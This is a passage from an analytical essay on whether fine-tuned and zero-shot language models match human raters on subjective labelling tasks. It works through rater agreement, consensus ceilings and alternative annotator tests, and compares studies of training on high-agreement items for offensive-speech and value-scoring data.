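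Better instructions might have helped as well. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, studied Schwartz's values in non-English posts and found that different language models interpreted the values differently. They repeatedly examined the models' errors and revised the prompt, which reduced how often the models wrongly attributed values to posts and brought the labels closer to those of experts. The result shows that one zero-shot score is a poor guide to what prompting can achieve, although agreeing with experts who know the theory is different from agreeing with a crowd.

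The third comparison, *rescaling* the zero-shot scores, is the most likely to separate habits from judgement. Researchers leave the model unchanged and use some human ratings to work out which rating each of its scores usually corresponds to. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes a range of such methods, from adding a constant to fitting a flexible curve. The Epstein data would need a separate conversion for each of the 19 values, because a single increasing curve for all of them would leave their order, and so the Spearman correlation, essentially unchanged.

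Rescaling a language model's ratings to match human ratings often works. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) did this with a small number of human labels. Even a standard logistic regression on the models' probabilities beat the raw ratings on every dataset and measure, while putting examples in the prompt did poorly. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, and the same items worked better as examples in the prompt. Epstein and colleagues had enough data for rescaling, with 3,715 training posts. GPT-4o had already scored all of them during preselection, so a first attempt at rescaling would not require running the model again.

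If rescaled scores came close to 0.294 on the held-out posts, most of the benefit of fine-tuning would come from correcting how the model uses the rating scale, and a simple conversion table could replace fine-tuning. If they stayed near 0.165, fine-tuning must have changed how the model reads posts. The humility figures give some reason to expect a result in between. GPT-4o's preselection scores for humility were almost unrelated to the raters' scores, so rescaling couldn't recover the raters' judgments and could only move every post's humility score towards the average.

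### Posts chosen by GPT-4o, raters from one country

Zero-shot GPT-4o may have done worse in this study than it would on an ordinary feed, because the researchers selected posts that GPT-4o itself had scored highly. That favours posts whose values it overestimates. If the zero-shot test used the same prompt as the selection step, many of those overestimates would have reappeared and lowered the correlation with raters. The researchers provide only one prompt for scoring values, the one they used to select posts, and do not say whether they also used it in the zero-shot test.

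The way posts were selected could also have made both versions of the model look more accurate than they are. Posts that express a value in a way GPT-4o doesn't detect were less likely to enter the dataset. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to incomprehensible posts or to posts that express few values. Testing on a random sample of posts would be the simplest way to find out which effect is larger.

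The raters were all Americans, and the posts all came from X. The same people rated the training posts and the held-out posts, which matters more if fine-tuning mainly taught GPT-4o their rating habits. An ability to notice humility might carry over to posts on Reddit or to raters in Brazil, but a habit of giving almost any post a point or two for humility would help only if the new raters did the same on their own form.

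## How hard is it to be closer to the consensus than one person is?

Raters agreed with fine-tuned GPT-4o more than they agreed with one another, and its scores were closer to the consensus than a typical rater's. Both results are easier to achieve than they sound. One person's scores are a noisy guide to what a group thinks, so any reasonable estimate of the group's average has an advantage over them. A simple model of ratings shows how large that advantage is.

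Suppose each post has an underlying mean for a given value, the average score it would get if the whole population rated it. Each rater's score is the underlying mean plus a personal deviation. The deviations are independent with variance s², so s is roughly how far a typical person is from the underlying mean.

If k people rate a post, we can compare each of them with the average of the other k − 1. They will differ partly because of the person's own deviation and partly because an average of k − 1 people is itself a little off. The expected squared distance is

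s² + s² ÷ (k − 1) = s² × k ÷ (k − 1).

Now take a language model whose typical error on the underlying mean is e, and compare it with the average of all k raters. Its expected squared distance is

e² + s² ÷ k.

With six raters, the person's figure is 1.2s² and the model's is e² + 0.17s², so the model's is lower whenever e² is below about 1.03s². The model can therefore be as far from the underlying mean as a typical person and still have the lower figure. If we treated a seventh person's scores as a model's, they would also have a lower figure than the other six people's on average, because we would compare the seventh person with an average of six people and each of the others with an average of only five.

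Fine-tuned GPT-4o did much better than this minimum. Its MAE was 0.763 and a typical rater's was 1.113, a ratio of 0.69. If all the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the squared distances have a ratio of 0.69² = 0.47, so

e² + 0.17s² = 0.47 × 1.2s²,

which gives e = 0.63s. An average of n people has an expected squared error of s² ÷ n, so the model was about as accurate as the average of two or three people. That is useful when every extra rater costs money, but it is a more modest result than "better than people" suggests.

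The same calculation works for the prompted classifier that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested on these ratings. They also report root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared distance), so we don't need to assume normal errors. It was 1.45 for the classifier and 1.74 for individual raters, which gives e = 0.82s, about as accurate as the average of one and a half people's ratings. Their MAE figures give 0.88s if we assume normal errors. The classifier did worse than raters on three values by MAE, but on only one, personal security, by squared error.

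These results are idealised, because real ratings are mostly zeros. Suppose five raters give a post 0 for dominance and one gives it 6. The five are each 1.2 points from the average of the others, and the sixth is 6 points away, so the average distance is 2. The average of all six scores is 1, so a model that answers 0 without reading the post has an error of 1, half the raters' average distance. Rounding also complicates the comparison, because Epstein and colleagues' formula for raters uses the unrounded average of the others' scores.

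### A model that ignores the post

A fixed list of scores, made up of each value's average across the training posts, would be a better standard than one person. Epstein and colleagues did not report on such a list.

The simple model of ratings shows when this baseline would beat a person. Let t² be the variance of the underlying means from post to post. A model that always gives the average has e² = t². Two raters' scores on that value have a correlation across posts of

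r = t² ÷ (t² + s²).

The baseline beats a person when t² is below 1.03s², or equivalently when r is below about 0.51. So when two people's scores on a value correlate at less than about 0.5, a model that reads nothing can come closer to the consensus than a typical person does.

The published average correlation of 0.201 cannot be used directly in this formula, because it was calculated across the 19 values within a post, not for one value across posts. But if raters' scores on a typical value correlated at 0.3 across posts, the baseline would have e = 0.65s, almost the same as fine-tuned GPT-4o. If they correlated at 0.2, the baseline would have e = 0.5s, which is better than fine-tuned GPT-4o. The MAE result is therefore weak evidence that the model can tell posts apart.

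### How high could the correlation go?

Disagreement between raters also limits how well any model can correlate with them. Within one post, let t² now be the variance of the underlying means across the 19 values. Two raters have only those means in common, so the correlation between them is again r = t² ÷ (t² + s²). The correlation between one rater and the underlying means is

t ÷ √(t² + s²) = √r.

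With r = 0.201, this limit is 0.45. One person's ratings can be expected to correlate with a perfect consensus at no more than about 0.45, and a model that predicted the population's average exactly would correlate no better with individual raters. The limit applies to any model that gives everyone the same answer, but a personalised model can exceed it by also predicting how each person deviates from the consensus.

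Fine-tuned GPT-4o's correlation of 0.294 is about two-thirds of this ceiling. But the true ceiling is probably lower, because the formula doesn't fit the data well. It predicts a correlation of 0.33 between one person and the average of five others, but Epstein and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.260 between one rater and the consensus of a post's other raters, typically five people.

One reason is that some posts divide people more than others. If raters correlated at 0.4 on half the posts and at 0 on the rest, the average would still be 0.2, but the predicted correlation with five others would fall to 0.28 and the ceiling to 0.32. In this hypothetical mixture, the correlation with the average of eight other people would be 0.29, consistent with the finding that fine-tuned GPT-4o matched a group of eight or more. If the real posts are similar, the model was already close to the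 best that a single set of answers can achieve.

Another reason is that the formula describes scores, while Spearman correlation uses ranks, and a small change in score can cause a large change in rank when most scores are tied at 0. Suppose a rater gives one value a 1 and the other 18 a 0. The zeros share the average rank of 9.5. If the rater raises one of them to 1, its rank jumps nine places to 18.5, and the correlation between the old and new scores is only 0.69. But raising the original 1 to a 6 changes no ranks. The result can therefore depend heavily on whether a rater scores a faint hint of a value such as humility as 0 or 1, but may not depend on whether the rater scores the value as weakly or strongly expressed.

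Averaging and rounding add to this. If one of five people rates a value 2 and the others rate it 0, the average is 0.4, which rounds to 0, so the value ties with all the others at 0. If that person rates it 3 instead, the average is 0.6, which rounds to 1, and the value ranks above all of them. The consensus ranking can thus depend on one point from one person, which makes it less reliable than the formula implies.

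A correlation is undefined when either set of ratings is all zeros, so the calculation leaves out some clear disagreements, such as when a rater sees no values in a post and GPT-4o sees six. It also leaves out posts where both sets are all zeros, which are perfect agreements, so the omissions could bias the average in either direction. A single rater probably gives 19 zeros more often than a consensus does, so the published correlations may be based on somewhat different sets of posts.

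Epstein and colleagues advise reading their correlations relative to one another, which works well for comparing models. In the simple model, disagreement between raters lowers every language model's correlation by the same factor. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.45 gives estimated correlations with the underlying consensus of 0.66 for fine-tuned GPT-4o and 0.37 for zero-shot GPT-4o, and leaves their ratio unchanged. Zero-shot GPT-4o fell short of a single person, so the standard is not trivial to meet.

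The advice is less convincing for comparisons between a model and a person, because a person's scores include their own deviations from the consensus, while a model trained on averages has mostly learned to leave such deviations out. People also agree more with the average of five strangers' scores than with one stranger's, but this doesn't show that the five have unusually good judgement.

### Separating opinions from slips

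The variance s² includes both stable differences of opinion and variation from slips and passing moods. Being closer to the consensus than one person is less impressive if that person misread the post than if they thought about it and disagreed.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, separate the two by looking at people who labelled the same item twice. They define a person's *primary label* as the one that person would give most often if asked about the item again and again. Let p be the probability that an answer differs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person differ when exactly one of them is such a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

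p = (1 − √(1 − 2 × self-disagreement rate)) ÷ 2.

Gordon and colleagues' main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that people labelled as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated labels. Few people labelled any one comment more than twice, so they pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. In one group, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 0.176.

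The next step corrects the split between "toxic" and "not toxic". If 60% of raters called a comment toxic, the corrected share is

(0.60 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65.

The correction always increases the majority's share, because labeling slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. The researchers then draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and test a classifier against all ten instead of one majority label.

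They applied this test to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label, and to a real one based on a popular design from a public competition. One of their measures is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Classifier and test | AUC | Precision | Recall |
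|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect majority predictor, majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect majority predictor, individual opinions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Real classifier, majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Real classifier, individual opinions | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Even a perfect majority predictor misses half of the individual judgements that a comment is toxic, because so many of them come from people the majority outvoted. The real classifier's AUC is 0.726, against 0.734 for the perfect one, so predicting the majority better would barely raise its AUC, though it could still improve its precision. On a task about which sense of a word a sentence uses, where people mostly agree, a perfect majority predictor gets 99.7% accuracy.

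To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues used 577 comments that some people had each labelled at least three times, and took each person's most common answer as their true opinion. The correction closed 27% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy based on those opinions, and 36% of the gap for AUC. Its results also depend on the method used to estimate p. When the researchers inferred slips from patterns across raters instead of from repeated labels, the perfect predictor's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.81.

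The correction can also erase real opinions. If p is 0.12, the average for this dataset, and one rater in ten calls a comment toxic, the formula reduces the toxic share to zero. It treats that rater's answer as a mistake, even if the rater would give the same answer every time.

Epstein and colleagues cite this approach as their reason for comparing models with individual raters, but they do not correct for slips. To do that, they would need the same people to rate the same posts more than once, ideally some days apart. If people often contradicted themselves about humility, much of the low agreement would be noise that no model could predict. A personalised model would have more to learn if people were consistent.

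### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a more direct way to decide whether a model can replace a rater. They recommend having at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how closely that rater's answer matches the remaining raters' answers, and do the same for the model's.
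2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

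The model and the person are both compared with the same remaining raters, which removes the small advantage that the seventh person had. Counting wins against each rater separately also prevents one very careless rater from inflating the model's result.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With zero-shot prompting, at least one model passed on eight. A model's raw score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items when classifying how pairs of words are related, yet it passed because the raters agreed only 33% of the time. It matched the majority on 68% of items when comparing chatbot conversations but won against none of the three experts. On a 1-to-5 scale for the quality of prompts, where the correlation between raters was 0.41, GPT-4o won against 69% of the raters and the smaller GPT-4o-mini won against 92%.

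The test is fairer than a comparison of average errors, but it is not much harder to pass. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their scoring always gives each item's majority answer or, on a numerical scale, its mean score. With normally distributed errors and no allowance, a model that gave every item the same overall average score would tend to win whenever raters correlated with each other at less than 0.5.

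Calderon and colleagues found something similar in their own results on ratings of machine-written summaries. The small open-weight model Mistral-v3 was the most likely to match or beat a rater, even though its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. People had given 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency, and Mistral was the only model that gave top scores about as often. Calderon and colleagues see this partly as a strength, since their test detects when a model uses the scale the way people do, which correlation misses. For a rare value such as dominance, though, the same property would reward a model for always answering 0. They suggest testing each question separately and giving more weight to rare answers, which would help in both cases.

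They also warn that weak or inconsistent raters can make a model look good. When agreement is low, they recommend a smaller allowance and more items, and they want researchers to always publish the agreement figure.

The Epstein data do not suit this test because each person rated 30 posts, only about nine of which were held out, and few people rated the same posts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for shared raters. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human answers for each, replaces one answer per item with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the data show with enough confidence that the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%. The paper tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which the older tests could not handle. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and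 in 47% when each used its best prompt.

Because alpha corrects for chance, this test is much harder to pass without reading the posts. In the simple model of ratings, replacing one of three people with a constant average score halves alpha. An alpha of 0.3 would fall to 0.15, well below the minimum of 0.23 that the margin allows. A constant answer could pass only if the raters' alpha were below about 0.17. This supports the advice of Omar and colleagues to use the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

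Some of the 19 values may not reach that level, and for those the test couldn't show whether GPT-4o can replace a rater. For the others, the held-out posts probably have enough ratings already, since the test needs only three ratings per post and often only about 100 posts. Running the test on the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores for each value would show where GPT-4o became an acceptable substitute for a rater only after fine-tuning.

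## Does it help to train only on items people agree about?

Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the 600 posts with the highest agreement out of 1,000. The usual argument for this is that clear examples teach a model more than contested ones, but people were debating that long before large language models. In *Exploiting 'Subjective' Annotations*, Reidsma and op den Akker (2008) asked how a machine learning system could use conversation labels that people often disagreed about.

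In 2009, Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman suggested leaving hard items out of the training data, because a model that tries to learn from them may start getting easy items wrong. In 2014, they reported seeing this effect in a word classification task (both papers are described in *Agreeing to Disagree*, by Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021). Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, tried removing low-agreement items on five language tasks, and their classifiers improved on four.

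### Five raters per tweet

Leonardelli and colleagues ran a much more controlled test, using tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Since most tweets are easy to judge, they first ran five versions of a classifier on 400,000 of them and picked equal numbers on which the versions all agreed, split 4–1 and split 3–2. They then asked five American workers on Mechanical Turk whether each tweet was offensive. To catch careless workers, they hid a tweet with a known answer in every group of five and dropped anyone who got fewer than 70% of these right. That left 10,753 tweets. The workers were unanimous on 42% of them, split 4–1 on 29% and split 3–2 on 28%.

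The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on sets of 900 tweets with their majority labels, one set for each level of agreement. Every set had the same mix of topics and was half offensive, so the sets differed mainly in how much people had agreed.

| Training tweets | Number | F1 on all test tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 |
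| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.728 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |

Training on the 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that a small, well-chosen training set may be enough. That saves computing time but not much money, because researchers learn which tweets are unanimous only after paying five people to rate them. In this dataset, 8% of the tweets were unanimously offensive, so finding 450 of them means rating about 5,600 tweets.

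A researcher who already has the ratings gains little by dropping the contested tweets. Dropping the 3–2 tweets raised F1 from 0.745 to 0.755, and the researchers give no margin of error. On the election tweets, F1 was higher with the 3–2 tweets included (0.742 against 0.732). When BERT had first trained on a large general collection of abusive tweets, dropping the 3–2 tweets raised the average F1 by only 0.004.

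The 3–2 labels also contain information. When the researchers replaced them with random labels, F1 for the model trained only on those tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505, about what guessing would give. Adding 900 tweets with their real 3–2 labels to the 900 unanimous ones lowered F1 from 0.746 to 0.723, while adding 900 with random labels lowered it to 0.684. These results count against another suggestion by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, to settle hard cases by flipping a coin.

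### Why scores fall on contested test items

Agreement mattered even more in the test data. The model trained on unanimous tweets had an F1 of 0.847 on unanimous test tweets, 0.763 on 4–1 tweets and 0.552 on 3–2 tweets. Training on 3–2 tweets instead barely raised F1 on 3–2 test tweets, to 0.567, and lowered it on unanimous ones to 0.662.

It is tempting to conclude that the models can't cope with ambiguous language. But even a perfect model would score much lower on contested tweets, because five people are too few to settle a close question. Suppose that 60% of the population would call a tweet offensive, and that the five raters are a random sample. Their majority says "not offensive" whenever two or fewer of them call it offensive:

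10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317.

A model that always gave the population's majority view would therefore get 32% of such tweets "wrong". If we look only at those that split 3–2, it would get 40% wrong. In general, if a share p of the population holds the majority view, the probability that a 3–2 vote points the same way is

p³(1 − p)² ÷ (p³(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p)³) = p.

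A 3–2 vote is exactly as reliable as asking one person, because two votes on each side cancel out. A 4–1 vote is as reliable as three people who all agree. With p = 0.6, a 4–1 vote favors the right side 77% of the time, and a unanimous vote 88%.

As a rough guess, suppose that the share of people who would call a tweet offensive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Five raters would then produce equal numbers of unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 tweets, which is not far from the real figures of 42%, 29% and 28%. Under this assumption, a model that always gave the population's majority view would match the five raters' majority on 98% of unanimous tweets, 89% of 4–1 tweets and 66% of 3–2 tweets.

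The same thing happens with other data. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) fine-tuned BERT on posts that three raters had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Accuracy was 80% on posts where the raters agreed and 58% where they didn't. Two other training methods that used the individual raters' answers did no better on the contested posts. Muhumuza and colleagues blame the labels rather than the training methods. The arithmetic supports this, since a 2–1 vote also depends on one person's answer. When Nakamura and colleagues compared whole tasks, they similarly found that language models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with one another.

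A model's score can therefore depend heavily on how many contested items are in the test. In Offenseval, a 2020 competition to detect offensive tweets, most entries had an F1 above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues had five people relabel 1,173 of the English test tweets. All five labels matched for 76% of the tweets, and only 10% split 3–2. The 81 best entries had an average F1 of 0.915 on the unanimous tweets, 0.817 on the 4–1 tweets and 0.656 on the 3–2 tweets. The weighted average of these scores is about 0.88 with the competition's mix of tweets and about 0.81 with the mix in the researchers' own dataset. (F1 scores don't average exactly like this, but the difference should be about the right size.) The competition was not unusually easy, since the researchers estimate that about 69% of the 400,000 tweets they started with would also have been unanimous.

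### Do contested items hurt larger models?

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the same tweets (*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*). They tested Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, open-weight models more than 60 times the size of BERT. They used 1,800 tweets from each level of agreement and measured accuracy on the whole test set.

| Training tweets | Number | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
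|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0 | 70.9% | 69.8% |
| Unanimous | 1,800 | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| 4–1 | 1,800 | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| 3–2 | 1,800 | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 3,600 | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Unanimous and 3–2 | 3,600 | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 3,600 | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| All three | 5,400 | 84.2% | 83.9% |

Contested tweets harmed these models much less than they harmed BERT. For Qwen, 1,800 tweets from any level of agreement worked about equally well. One possible reason is that these models have already learned a lot about offensive language, so fine-tuning mostly teaches them where this group of raters draws the line, and a 3–2 vote helps show this.

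Both models did best when trained on the full set of tweets. Lu and colleagues credit its mix of clear and contested tweets, but it was also three times as large as the sets drawn from a single level of agreement. Training on 600 tweets from each level would have separated the effect of the mix from the effect of size.

However, the difference in training-set size matters to someone deciding whether to discard ratings, because filtering always leaves less data. Leaving out the 3–2 tweets lowered Llama's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and Qwen's by 1.6. Including them also did not make the models worse at easy cases, the harm Beigman Klebanov and Beigman had feared. Llama's accuracy on unanimous test tweets was 96.0% with the 3–2 tweets in the training set and 93.3% without them, and Qwen's was 95.8% with them and 95.4% without.

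Lu and colleagues also conclude that 4–1 tweets are the best single kind to train on. This is uncertain because their training sets contained different shares of offensive tweets. They had only 475 unanimously offensive tweets, so at most 26% of the unanimous set was offensive, compared with at least 43% of the 3–2 set. The 4–1 set and the test set were both about one-third offensive. A model trained on a different share from the test set's may flag too few or too many tweets, so the 4–1 tweets could have given the best results simply because their share was close to the test set's. When the researchers tested the Llama models on a different hate speech dataset, all three were between 59.0% and 59.4% accurate, hardly better than Llama without training.

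The fine-tuned models came close to the rough limits calculated above. The first row of the next table gives the accuracy of a model that always answers "not offensive".

| Model | Unanimous | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not offensive" | 79% | 60% | 55% |
| Zero-shot GPT-4o | 93% | 80% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on all levels | 96% | 86% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on all levels | 96% | 86% | 65% |
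| Estimated best possible | 98% | 89% | 66% |

If the estimate is about right, models can improve very little on tweets that split raters 3–2, at least when the test is matching the majority of five raters. More raters per test tweet would make it easier to tell good models apart.

The level of agreement can also matter for examples in a prompt. Lu and colleagues gave the larger Qwen2.5 72B one offensive and one inoffensive tweet as examples. Its accuracy was 77.9% when annotators had been unanimous on both tweets and 82.6% when they had split 3–2 on both, perhaps because contested examples better show the boundary between offensive and inoffensive. With GPT-4o, the choice made almost no difference (80.9% and 81.2%).

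All this makes it doubtful that Epstein and colleagues gained much by choosing the 600 posts with the highest agreement. Training on all 1,000 might have worked at least as well. Their labels were also steadier than a 3–2 vote, because each averaged the scores of at least seven people. But their task was to score 19 values from 0 to 6, which is very different from saying whether a tweet is offensive, so contested posts might affect GPT-4o differently.

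### When the crowd agrees on the wrong thing

Raters can agree closely and still be answering a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. Zaman and Garimella (2025), in *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows*, wanted to know how often hosts and guests on American cable news disagree. They hired crowd workers to label examples for training a model to sort 2.13 million exchanges into agreement, disagreement and neutral.

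In the first round, three workers labelled each of 1,000 exchanges. They agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about zero. The researchers kept only 459 exchanges after using Cleanlab, a program that infers consensus labels and estimates their reliability. They then paid to have another 1,000 labelled and ran Cleanlab again, but adding the new labels mostly lowered accuracy.

One of the researchers went through the labels and found that this was because workers often counted "mm-hm" and "yeah" as agreement, even when the guest was only acknowledging that the host had spoken. The researchers had meant to count agreement only when the guest endorsed the host's claim. They checked every ambiguous exchange by hand and kept 712.

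The table gives the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the crowd's labels alone, without 500 further examples that the authors had labelled with GPT-4's help.

| Model | First round | Both rounds, before hand-checking | After hand-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 72.2% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.0% | 62.5% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 62.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.1% | 64.1% | Not tested |

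The test data changed along with the training data, so the higher scores may not be due to cleaner training data alone. Each column uses a different test set, taken from the same batch of labels as the training set. If a fifth of the labels in the middle column's test set were wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 80%. Removing ambiguous exchanges may also have made the last test easier. Running all the models on the same 253 hand-checked exchanges would show how cleaning the training data affected them.

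It is also unclear how much data the final models trained on. Zaman and Garimella describe a final collection of 1,671 exchanges, but their results table lists only 459 for training and 253 for testing, which add up to the 712 exchanges checked by hand.

There is some better evidence that the final DeepSeek model works. One author checked 100 of its labels from each of the 24 shows and found that between 85% and 89% were right. The researchers didn't check the earlier versions this way, so we can't tell from this how much the cleaning helped.

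Choosing only items that workers labelled the same way would not have fixed the "mm-hm" problem. If all three workers hear "yeah" as agreement, the exchange gets a unanimous label and passes any such filter. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented many of these labels. Whether the labels were mistakes depends on the research question. For a study of what ordinary viewers hear as agreement, the workers' labels might have been right, and the hand-checking would have replaced the crowd's judgement with that of two researchers.

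Another option is to keep all the items and discount unreliable raters, as Dawid and Skene's method does. *REALM* (2026) builds this step into fine-tuning a language model. This approach probably would not have fixed the "mm-hm" problem either if most workers shared the habit, because the few who followed the researchers' definition would have looked unreliable.

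## Does the gain hold for other labellers, tasks and newer models?

How much fine-tuning helps also depends on whose labels the model learns. In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) asked five groups of people to label the same online comments. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on each group's majority labels.

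The 494 comments were in German and came from the discussion pages of two Swiss newspapers, whose moderators had hidden or deleted some of them. Raters first decided whether a comment was harmful. If it was, they classified it as hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, or toxic speech, such as an insult that isn't about group membership. At least three raters from each group judged every comment.

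| Group | People | Krippendorff's alpha, harmful or not |
|---|---|---|
| Trained research assistants | 3 | 0.51 |
| Activists from a women's rights organization | 107 | 0.46 |
| Crowd workers from Prolific | 53 | 0.39 |
| Citizen science volunteers | 24 | 0.34 |
| Crowd workers from the data company Appen | 17 | 0.08 |

Three experts, all authors on the paper, set the reference answers. They agreed on almost 80% of the comments at first and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. The research assistants' majority labels had an F1 of 0.84 for harmful speech when measured against these answers. Zero-shot GPT-4o-mini had 0.79, and the other groups scored no higher.

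The next table shows how the model did after training on 250 labels from each group. Most of its figures come from counts in Umansky and colleagues' supplement. The last column is the average F1 for hate speech, toxic speech and harmless comments.

| GPT-4o-mini | Precision, harmful | Recall, harmful | F1, harmful | Accuracy, harmful or not | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 76% | 0.65 |
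| Research assistants' labels | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Prolific workers' labels | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 79% | 0.47 |
| Volunteers' labels | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Activists' labels | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 75% | 0.59 |
| Appen workers' labels | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 71% | 0.57 |

Only the research assistants' labels raised F1, and 100 of those labels were too few to do so (F1 was 0.78 for harmful speech). Umansky and colleagues conclude that labels help only if the people who made them recognize hate speech better than the model does before fine-tuning.

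The improvement came from higher precision. Before training, GPT-4o-mini missed only 12 of the 238 harmful comments but wrongly flagged 106 of the 256 harmless ones. After training on the research assistants' labels, it wrongly flagged only 40 harmless comments but missed 39 harmful ones, though Umansky and colleagues say that recall did not suffer much. The model got no better at identifying toxic speech, with an F1 of 0.57 both before and after training.

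F1 for harmful speech ignores harmless comments that a model labels correctly. The Prolific workers' labels helped too when measured by accuracy, which counts all correct decisions and rose from 76% to 79%. But these workers hardly ever chose "toxic", and the model trained on their labels never did, which explains its very low score on three classes.

### How large was the gain?

A change of prompt complicates the comparison. The zero-shot model answered in two steps, as the raters did, but the researchers trained the other models with a new prompt that offered all three classes at once. The untrained model did worse with the new prompt, and its three-class F1 was 0.56 instead of 0.65. It is unclear from the supplement whether the researchers also tested the fine-tuned models with the new prompt. If they did, the 0.06 gain in F1 from training on the research assistants' labels compares results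 from different prompts, and the gain with the same prompt is 0.15.

For harmful speech, the untrained model's F1 with the new prompt is 0.75 if we count every comment it called toxic as one it called harmful, as the researchers did for the other models. The supplement gives an F1 of only 0.54 because it counts those comments as ones the model called harmless.

The test probably also overstates how well the fine-tuned models do, because the researchers seem to have included the comments each model was trained on. Each model's published counts add up to 494, which is the total number of comments. If a model had memorized the research assistants' labels for its 250 training comments and judged the other 244 as it did before training, its F1 for harmful speech would be about 0.82, assuming the assistants' precision and recall were both 0.84. More than half of the rise from 0.79 to 0.83 could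 therefore come from memorization. Some memorization is plausible because the models went through their training comments five times. Scores on only the other 244 comments would settle this.

### Experts' answers and a crowd's consensus are different targets

In the Epstein study, the same crowd supplied the training labels and the reference answers. Umansky and colleagues scored every model against the experts' answers, whichever group had labelled its training data. A model could therefore learn exactly how activists label comments and still score low.

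Something like this seems to have happened. The activists had the highest precision and the lowest recall for harmful speech of any group, so they flagged few comments but were usually right by the experts' standard. The model trained on their labels showed the same pattern.

Memorization can't explain this, because the model trained on only 100 of the activists' labels must also have applied a stricter standard to comments it had not trained on. About 48 of its 100 training comments were harmful by the experts' standard, which leaves 190 harmful comments outside the training set. At its original recall of 95%, the model would have caught about 180 of those 190, but it caught only 146 harmful comments in total.

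So the study doesn't show that a model fails to learn a crowd's own consensus. The results for the activists suggest that a model can learn at least part of a group's consensus from 100 examples. The researchers could test this directly by comparing each model with its own group's labels on comments outside the training set, and they already have those labels.

Whether the activists' labels did harm depends on what the model is for. A newspaper that wants to apply the experts' definition should not train on them, but a researcher should if the goal is to learn which comments these activists would find harmful.

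The research assistants may have come closest to the experts partly because of their training, so their result doesn't show that crowd workers are careless. But the Appen workers' alpha of 0.08 is hard to explain except by carelessness, since the other groups used the same instructions.

### How well do newer models do without training?

Models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may not need fine-tuning as much. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models on their 14 political science tasks, from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Each task was a yes-or-no question about each of 100 texts, such as whether the text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The models and the three human raters had the same written instructions.

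| Tasks | Alpha among the three raters | Alpha between models and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
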